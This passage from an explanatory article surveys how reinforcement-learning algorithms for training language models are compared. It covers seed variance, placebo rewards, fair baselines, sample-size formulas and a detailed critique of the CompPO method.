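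Using one framework for all algorithms doesn't guarantee that each works properly. CISPO scored 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, far below the untrained model, and clipping affected 73% to 85% of its updates. Li calls the failure pathological, and it suggests a problem with that implementation or its settings more than a weakness in CISPO, which did very well in a much larger experiment at Meta.

### PPO, REINFORCE and DPO

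OXRL did not train any models with PPO, but several earlier comparisons did. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. RLOO, which adds the leave-one-out baseline, also beat DPO. The researchers attribute PPO's weaker results to safeguards designed for policies that start from random weights. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so large, destructive updates are rare. In their runs, clipping applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did not hurt performance.

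PPO's results also depend on how researchers run it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also from 2024, lists three choices as key to good results with PPO: normalising the advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. Large batches helped especially with code. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes an experiment in which Lambert and others switched to PPO on the same preference data, which raised the average score by 1.2 points. A much larger reward model then brought no reliable further gain.

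Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 algorithms equal tuning budgets. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, and the study took more than 3,500 training runs. They trained 2-billion-parameter models either to summarise Reddit posts or to be helpful and harmless in dialogue. A larger model then compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised model it started from.

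| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its 95% interval extends 6 or 7 points either way. GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries could easily be due to chance, but its 17-point lead over PPO is too large to be. IPO's ranking depends on the task. The abstract lists it among the consistently best algorithms, but in dialogue it barely matched the supervised model.

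The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of $w$ would be measured as $0.3+0.4w$ on average, so every true difference would shrink to 40% of its size. The top models may therefore differ more than their close scores suggest. No model's expected measured win rate could then exceed 70%, so GRPO's 75% would have to be partly luck. Alternatively, the judge's errors may have favoured GRPO's style.

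These comparisons agree more on the benefit of training on fresh responses than on which algorithm's formula is best. SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points in OXRL at 1.5 billion parameters, and RLOO beat DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. Spangher and colleagues used a version of DPO that, unlike the standard one, collected new preferences during training, and it did about as well as REINFORCE and GRPO. This suggests that much of DPO's usual disadvantage comes from learning on recorded responses. At 0.5 billion parameters, however, SGRPO scored 1.5 points below DPO and used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods. Li did not test SGRPO on the two larger models.

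### Gains that depend on the task or the starting algorithm

For small models, parts of GRPO seem unnecessary. Carrino and colleagues removed its probability ratios and clipping, then trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. On five English maths benchmarks, the simplified version averaged 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO. On two Chinese benchmarks, it did better with both Qwen models and worse with Llama. Other parts clearly mattered. When the smallest model learned only from answers that were better than average, its English score fell to 17.0%, below the 19.8% it had before training. Replacing the group comparison with the raw reward also lowered all three models' scores.

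PPO and GRPO can also perform almost equally well at this scale. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

Experiments with more seeds have tended to find small differences too. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) trained each method with three seeds to test whether variants designed to keep answers diverse preserved more ways of solving a problem. The variants' results overlapped with plain GRPO's, and all methods scored well below the untrained model on this measure. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) used 12 seeds per method to compare ways of choosing training problems. Plain GRPO with uniform sampling raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 10.9% to 21.1%. The nine alternatives averaged between 18.7% and 22.0%, so the best of them added less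 than a point to GRPO's gain of about ten.

An algorithm that does better on one task can do worse on another. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) introduces a method that needs only one response per question instead of a group. The method beat GRPO on maths, by 1.1 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but GRPO was ahead on code at all three model sizes tested. The paper limits its claim about accuracy accordingly. The new method could still be useful because it requires less sampling.

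An addition to an algorithm may also fix a weakness that another algorithm doesn't have. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems in ten short stages. Performance often rose within a stage and then collapsed. A controller called CARE used the results of each stage to decide which checkpoint to continue from and how long to train next. At 3 billion parameters, CARE raised the average final score under REINFORCE from 4.9% to 9.5%, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.4 to 8.9 points. Under GRPO, the model scored 4.7% with CARE and 6.8% without it.

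Lin reports that, at 7 billion parameters, an early advantage of 4 to 6 points under REINFORCE fell to about zero under GRPO, but the switch of algorithm may not be the main reason. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin puts the early advantage at 14.1 points over three seeds and attributes it to a single lucky run. Two more seeds reduced it to 2 points before GRPO was introduced. The interval under GRPO runs from −9.4 to +6.8 points, so it doesn't rule out a useful gain. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% and none of the combinations finished above 22.2%, so training lowered the score in every case.

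In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested common techniques one at a time to see whether their effects depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Averaging the loss over tokens helped base models but did little for models that had already been post-trained. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards helped on easy problems, where nearly all answers to a question earn the same reward. Raising the upper clipping limit helped the post-trained models explore. These findings could explain how papers can report their results correctly and still give conflicting advice.

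The researchers then combined two of the techniques with the basic PPO loss and reported higher average scores than GRPO and DAPO on six maths benchmarks. The combination subtracts the group average from each reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and averages the loss over tokens. It is simpler than DAPO, but it is a new method, and the same researchers chose its parts and ran the comparison.

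### Learning faster or reaching a higher ceiling

Most comparisons stop every method after the same amount of training. An algorithm that leads at that point may simply learn faster, while another would end up higher if training continued. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

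Here $R(C)$ is the share of correct answers on held-out problems after using compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose algorithms P and Q both start at 0.30 and have $B=2$. P has a ceiling of 0.52 and takes 1,000 GPU-hours to get halfway from 0.30 to its ceiling, while Q has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

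| GPU-hours | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The curves cross at about 2,500 GPU-hours. A developer with 1,000 GPU-hours should choose P, and one with 16,000 should choose Q.

Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons. They mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, generating 16 answers to each. Three repeated runs of their final recipe, ScaleRL, gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 for the performance ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

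Some choices mainly affected training speed. PipelineRL, which sends updated parameters to the generating machines without waiting for them to finish a batch, reached about the same ceiling sooner because fewer machines sat idle. Performance was similar with division by the group's standard deviation (as in GRPO), division by the batch's standard deviation, or no division (as in Dr. GRPO). Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short test would have favoured the settings with the lower ceiling.

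Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling substantially. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer also raised it substantially, from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs. The same mismatch caused the differences that Qi and colleagues saw disappear in FP16.

But when Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and removed one component at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings. Going back from CISPO to DAPO's loss mainly slowed learning, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77, and removing the 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Several components probably protect against the same instability, so each one helps an unstable recipe much more than a stable one. The researchers recommend keeping these components anyway. The 32-bit arithmetic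 did help a larger mixture-of-experts model, and CISPO was less sensitive to its clipping setting than DAPO's loss.

A fitted ceiling is reliable only if the run has come close enough to it. Early in training, when $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

$$R(C)-R_0\approx(A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

A high ceiling with a late midpoint can then produce the same curve as a low ceiling with an early one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the levelling-off usually comes late, beyond most training budgets. In that paper, a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises with the logarithm of computing, fitted the data about as well. In maths, both formulas gave highly reliable predictions up to twice the computing used for the fit, but their predictions varied more in coding and planning.

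### Why small experiments can miss an effect

All the OXRL runs together took about 235 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a single run before fitting their curve, because the early part is too irregular. The hardware differs, but the gap is so large that OXRL provides almost no evidence about ceilings. Its results are more relevant to a developer with a similar compute budget.

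Small experiments and large systems also differ in the age of the responses they train on, which affects clipping. Small experiments often update the policy on responses it has just generated, so the probability ratios stay close to 1 and clipping rarely takes effect. Large systems generate responses and train at the same time to keep all the machines busy. In ScaleRL, a response can come from a policy that is eight updates old, which gives the ratios more time to drift from 1. Methods that handle those ratios differently, such as GSPO and CISPO, would then have more effect. This would reconcile Khatri and colleagues' results with the small experiments in which removing clipping did no harm, although none of these teams tested the explanation directly.

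A gain in a small experiment may also vanish in a large one. Khatri and colleagues found recipes that looked better on small budgets and then fell behind on larger ones. When the real training run will be much larger, there is therefore reason to distrust a small experiment, whether it shows a gain or no effect. But a difference in scale can't explain why a claim fails at the same scale where its developers made it.

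### Changes that other laboratories adopted

Several algorithmic changes have spread beyond the groups that proposed them:

- DAPO's higher upper clipping limit is a common default. Khatri and colleagues included it in their starting recipe for that reason, and Liu and colleagues' *Tricks or Traps?* found that it helped some models.
- The Chinese company MiniMax used CISPO and 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer. Khatri and colleagues then found that both raised the ceiling of their starting recipe.
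- Mistral, a French AI company, used PipelineRL for its Magistral models, and Khatri and colleagues confirmed that it saved computing.
- Magistral's developers also divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Khatri and colleagues found this marginally better than the alternatives, and it is part of the combination in *Tricks or Traps?*.

Adoption is weaker evidence than an experiment, because laboratories copy each other and rarely publish what they tried and rejected. But a company that uses tens of thousands of GPU-hours on a run has a strong reason to drop a component that doesn't help. The best-supported items on the list are those that Khatri and colleagues also tested, and most of these keep training stable or reduce the compute needed.

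Other developers may adopt only part of an algorithm. Khatri and colleagues kept DAPO's filter for groups with identical rewards but did not generate replacements. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which describes an image-quality model, compared the full DAPO procedure with GRPO. DAPO improved the correlation between predictions and reference scores by less than 0.01, but it needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time. The final model used GRPO. Yu and colleagues had reported that DAPO took almost no extra time on their own system, so whether the algorithm is worth using can depend on the laboratory.

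## How can a practitioner test a claimed improvement?

Tests of a claimed gain vary widely in cost. Scoring two finished models again may take hours, while repeating a large training run 16 times can cost more than the original project. It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, because a claim that fails one may not be worth an expensive test. The table lists the tests roughly in order of cost.

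| Test | False explanation it checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score the new model and its starting model under identical settings | The reported starting score was too low | Evaluation only |
| Test both on questions written after their training data ended | Leaked questions | Evaluation only |
| Read responses and compare quality at equal length | Reward hacking or padding | Evaluation and reading time |
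| Run the baseline in a second codebase | A software fault | One or two training runs |
| Remove the new component and change nothing else | Some other change made at the same time | A few runs |
| Train with a random or format-only reward | A gain that doesn't depend on the reward | A few runs |
| Tune both methods equally and give them equal compute | Poor settings or too little training for the baseline | Ten or more runs |
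| Repeat training with new seeds | A lucky run | A few runs to dozens |
| Repeat everything with another model family or reward model | A quirk of one model or reward | At least double |

### Tests that need no training

Testing models under identical settings means using the same sampling, length limit and scoring rule. Prompts are harder to equalise because different models do best with different ones, so a fair test includes two or three prompts for each model. It also includes a count of the tokens in each answer. Lambert points out that reasoning models score higher when they write more, and that few comparisons control for this.

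The choice of benchmark affects how small a difference the test can detect. Lambert lists noise measurements from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which evaluated 14 models three times each. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, 0.54 on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per question, and 0.25 on MATH. A 1-point difference between two evaluations is therefore well within the noise on GPQA and well outside it on MATH. These figures cover only variation between evaluations of the same finished model, not variation between training runs.

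New questions may be harder than old ones and lower every score, so a practitioner learns more by checking whether the new method still outscores the baseline and whether both still outscore the starting model.

A practitioner who picks a checkpoint by its score needs enough questions to make that choice and a separate set for the final test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two datasets when tested on about 36 questions from each, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 from each. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two tests of another checkpoint from the project gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. A gap that large suggests a difference in settings, but Verma has not found the cause.

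### Checks on the reward

When the reward comes from a reward model or a judge, the main check is to plot an independent measure of quality against both training steps and KL divergence. If two algorithms follow the same curve against KL but one moves along it in fewer training steps, the gain is in speed. Retraining with both algorithms on a second reward model, fitted to different data, shows whether the winner was only better at exploiting the first one.

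The training reward can also fail to reveal a drop in accuracy. In one of Verma's runs, it held steady at about 0.50 while the agent's accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A flat reward may instead mean that GRPO has little to learn from, because the answers within most groups receive identical rewards. If rewards within groups vary, the run may only be slow, and stopping it early could make a sound baseline look like a failure.

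A placebo run keeps everything the same except the reward, which becomes random or depends only on the format of the answer. Any gain that remains did not require information about which answers were right. A comparison of two algorithms needs a placebo run for each. Suppose the new algorithm scores 70% with correct rewards and 58% with random ones, and the baseline scores 64% and 53%. The new algorithm leads by 6 points with correct rewards, but it also leads by 5 with random ones. Using correct rewards instead of random ones adds 12 points for the new algorithm and 11 for the baseline.

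A single placebo run, in which a model is trained with random rewards, can mislead badly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from after a further 5 billion tokens of more specialised text. Both checkpoints were trained on the earlier one's answers to maths problems, with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, but one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A placebo therefore needs as many seeds as the real training, and the comparison should be between averages.

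A computer program generated the test problems, so leaked questions cannot fully explain these gains. Lambert's claim that random rewards should help only models with certain kinds of contamination now looks too strong. A placebo gain is a reason to test for leakage, but it does not prove that leakage occurred.

The experiments also show why a new method and its baseline must start from the same checkpoint, not just from models with the same score. Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

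### A fair baseline

Running the baseline in a second codebase is a good way to catch software faults, because two independent programs are unlikely to contain the same one. Their results should differ by no more than the normal variation between seeds. As a quicker check for serious faults, Lambert suggests looking at scores on general-knowledge tests such as MMLU. Ordinary post-training barely changes these scores, so a drop of 10 to 20 points usually means something is broken.

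Equal tuning means trying as many settings for the baseline as for the new method, counting those the new method's developers tried while inventing it. The range of settings also matters, because if the best learning rate is the highest one tested, a still higher one might have been better. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range and then searching more finely around the best.

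Equal compute is harder to define, because two methods may train on the same number of responses while one also discards many others or trains an extra network. Reporting scores both at equal numbers of responses and at equal GPU-hours lets readers compare the methods on either measure.

### How many training runs?

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much the score varies when only the seed changes. For two methods with $n$ runs each, Verma gives the standard formula:

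$$n\approx\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs. The constants $z_\alpha=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$ correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If $\sigma$ is 2.0 points, about what Li found for DPO and its variants, detecting a 2-point gain takes $15.7\times4/4\approx16$ runs per method. If $\sigma$ is 0.6, the formula gives 1.4, but it underestimates when so few runs are needed, and an exact calculation gives three. With the 5-point variation in Verma's own experiments, about 98 runs per method are needed. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

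The value of $\sigma$ must come from separate training runs. The ups and downs between checkpoints of one run are not a substitute. It does include noise from the final evaluation, which is cheap to reduce:

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of times each finished model takes the test. Suppose training contributes 2 points and a single pass over AIME contributes 4.8. With one pass per model, $\sigma$ is 5.2 and a 2-point gain takes about 106 runs per method. With 32 passes, $\sigma$ is about 2.2 and the number falls to 19. Extra evaluation therefore saves a great deal of training, but it can't bring the number below 16.

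Verma found that using 4-bit weights also reduced the variation. These runs had about a third of the standard deviation of ordinary BF16 runs, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 6. But a result at 4 bits may not hold at the precision a developer plans to use.

A rough estimate of $\sigma$, the standard deviation between seeds, should come first, because it shows which experiments are worth running. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a $\sigma$ of about 4.4 points when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and concludes that accuracy differences between single runs at this scale are noise. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability would have required about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. The paper recommends repeating a run with new seeds before testing any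 changes. If the estimate comes from only three seeds, though, the true $\sigma$ could plausibly be half as large or several times larger.

### When 16 runs cost too much

One option is to screen many ideas in short runs and repeat only the best ones in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues first tested each change for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices became unstable beyond that point. They then combined the best changes and removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Screening is good at finding broken methods, but it can also discard a method that starts slowly and ends up performing better.

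Fitted learning curves get more information from each long run because they use every evaluation. A developer can check a curve, as Khatri and colleagues did, by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the second. They estimated their 2-point margin of error for the ceiling by repeating a single recipe. Applying that margin to other recipes assumes that their results vary by the same amount from seed to seed, and an unstable baseline probably varies more.

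The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula used. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a formula with no ceiling fitted the data about as well as one with a ceiling. Unless a run has clearly begun to level off, fitting both formulas and reporting the range of predictions is safer than quoting one ceiling.

The remaining option is to run fewer seeds and state a wider uncertainty. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods extends about 4.5 points on either side of the estimate. A measured gain of 2 points is then compatible with anything from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 6.5. That gain may still be a good reason to try the method, particularly if it requires nothing extra. Developers should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding seeds until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

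### CompPO: a worked example

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, August 2026) introduced CompPO, a variant of PPO. CompPO is a good test case because the paper includes more controls than most.

PPO has to decide how much of the final reward each token deserves. It works backwards from the end of the response, and the credit usually shrinks by the same factor at every token. CompPO varies that factor according to the policy's attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it produces the next one:

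$$\delta_t=r_t+\kappa_tV_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\kappa_t\,A_{t+1}$$

$V_t$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that token (normally zero until the end), and $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.95. The gate $\kappa_t$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and is higher when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. With a constant gate, these are the usual PPO equations. CompPO also replaces PPO's large value model with a small one that reuses the policy's internal activations.

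Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with five seeds per method and tested it on 500 held-out problems. The model scored 42.4% before training, 53.8% after GRPO and 61.4% after CompPO.

The 7.6-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in training, given five runs of each method and a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.7 points for GRPO and 0.45 for CompPO. The shared settings don't explain it either. The researchers tried the same three learning rates and three KL strengths for both methods, and CompPO's worst combination (58.0%) beat GRPO's best (53.8%). CompPO did best with the strongest KL penalty tested, so a wider search might have raised its score.

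The seeds rank in the same order under both methods, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the runs were independent. The training problems may have come in the same order under both methods for each seed, but the methods' responses differ from early in training, so such close agreement is surprising.

The tests that remove one component at a time are the strongest part of the paper. All the final scores below are averages over five seeds.

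| Gate | Value model | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Standard | 52.6% |
| From attention | Standard | 55.2% |
| Constant | New | 56.4% |
| From attention, shuffled between tokens | New | 58.7% |
| Average for each part of the response | New | 59.7% |
| From attention | New | 61.4% |

The gate and the new value model both help, and they help more together. But fitting the gate to the particular response matters less than the headline result suggests. With the new value model, the full gate adds 5.0 points over a constant one. A fixed schedule based only on position in the response adds 3.3 points, and even shuffled gates add 2.3. Matching the gate to what the policy did at each token adds the remaining 1.7 points.

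The stability controls may matter more than the gate. In the main experiments, the value model had a warm-up period, and an automatic controller lowered the learning rate and tightened other limits when training showed signs of trouble, including a fall in accuracy on the 500 test problems. Shi and colleagues left out both controls in a separate comparison with PPO, in which CompPO was stable in 10 of 12 runs and PPO in 3. At one combination of learning rate and KL strength, CompPO finished at 60.2% in a single run with the controls and averaged 44.6% in two somewhat shorter runs without them. It is unclear from the paper whether the GRPO baseline had the controller. If it didn't, the controller may explain part of CompPO's lead over GRPO, which is 5.5 points at the best checkpoints and 7.6 at the final ones. The lead grows because GRPO lost 2.4 points between its best and final checkpoints,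 while CompPO lost only 0.3.

The gain is smaller on tests that were not used in training or tuning. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 58.2% before training, 57.5% after GRPO and 61.7% after CompPO. GRPO made the model slightly worse, so it was an easy baseline to beat. More than half of CompPO's lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2024, where the CompPO model answered five more of the 30 questions correctly. Weighting every question equally, instead of every benchmark, reduces the lead from 4.3 points to about 2.3.

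A stronger baseline narrows the gap further. GRPO used only four responses per question, and when a model is right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of such groups have identical rewards and provide no training signal. Shi and colleagues also ran GRPO once with eight questions and eight responses to each, four times as many responses per update. That run scored 60.2% on the seven benchmarks, 1.5 points below CompPO. A single AIME question changes that average by half a point.

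CompPO therefore passes the tests for shared tuning, training seeds and removal of components, but only on one model and one set of problems. It partly passes the test on another model family. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored higher than GRPO on all seven benchmarks, by 3.9 points on average, but each method was trained only once.

Nobody has yet reported a rerun in a second codebase, and the paper does not specify whether the value model's errors also update the policy network, so a programmer could not be sure of reproducing the method from the text. Shi and colleagues kept no records of hardware or running time, so although the methods had equal numbers of responses, it is unknown whether they used equal compute. There is also no placebo run, and no test on questions clearly newer than both models, such as AIME 2026. The most informative next experiment would probably be to run GRPO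 with the larger groups, the same controller and five seeds, then test it on all seven outside benchmarks.

### How laboratories choose algorithms

Laboratories that build models rarely run this whole procedure. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a family of open models, explains that reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive to test every dataset and algorithm. The team tried new algorithms on maths alone and judged each dataset by the trend over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. It occasionally trained on the full mixture to check that it was stable. The team chose the mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model this way and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter model.

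Most of the resulting algorithm came from other groups. It is GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, plus truncated importance sampling and DAPO's higher clipping limit. The team also tried treating overlong responses specially, but dropped this because the gains were inconsistent. For SFT and DPO, it compared several learning rates on its benchmarks and then asked the best checkpoints informal questions, a step the report calls "vibe-tests".

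Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last few training runs. For Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 recipe, the team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. The largest runs are harder to repeat. Ai2 continued training its 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, so sixteen such runs would take about 1.8 million GPU-hours.

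Lambert advises running several seeds with the best settings and keeping the strongest model. This is sensible for a team building a product, because users get that one model. For a researcher comparing algorithms, the average across runs is the right figure, because the best run is biased upwards as a measure of the algorithm's performance.

Frontier companies disclose much less. According to Lambert, they track a small set of internal evaluations, many of them private, along with human comparisons and A/B tests. They also work to reduce noise in those evaluations so that they can detect smaller differences between training runs. Because outsiders can't tell which public benchmarks a company trained towards and which it held back, Lambert treats slightly different scores in two companies' announcements as equal. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, provide an unusually detailed public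 example of how a large company can screen algorithms, though their work doesn't show how Meta chose the ones in its products.

### What to report

Conferences ask for some of this information but don't require a particular number of runs. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked authors in its 2025 checklist whether they reported error bars, what kind of variation the bars covered and how much compute the experiments used. Authors could answer no if they gave a reason.

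The kind of variation behind an error bar matters most for post-training, because error bars from repeated evaluation and repeated training look the same. Verma recommends giving the number of seeds and the size of the test next to every gain. By that standard, a 5-point gain over 16 seeds with an interval that excludes zero is a result, while a 2-point gain from one seed is only "a hope". *Olmo 3* labels its results clearly. It reports an average score after reinforcement learning of 74.1 when DPO came first and 71.9 when it did not, and states in the caption that these figures come from a single evaluation run.
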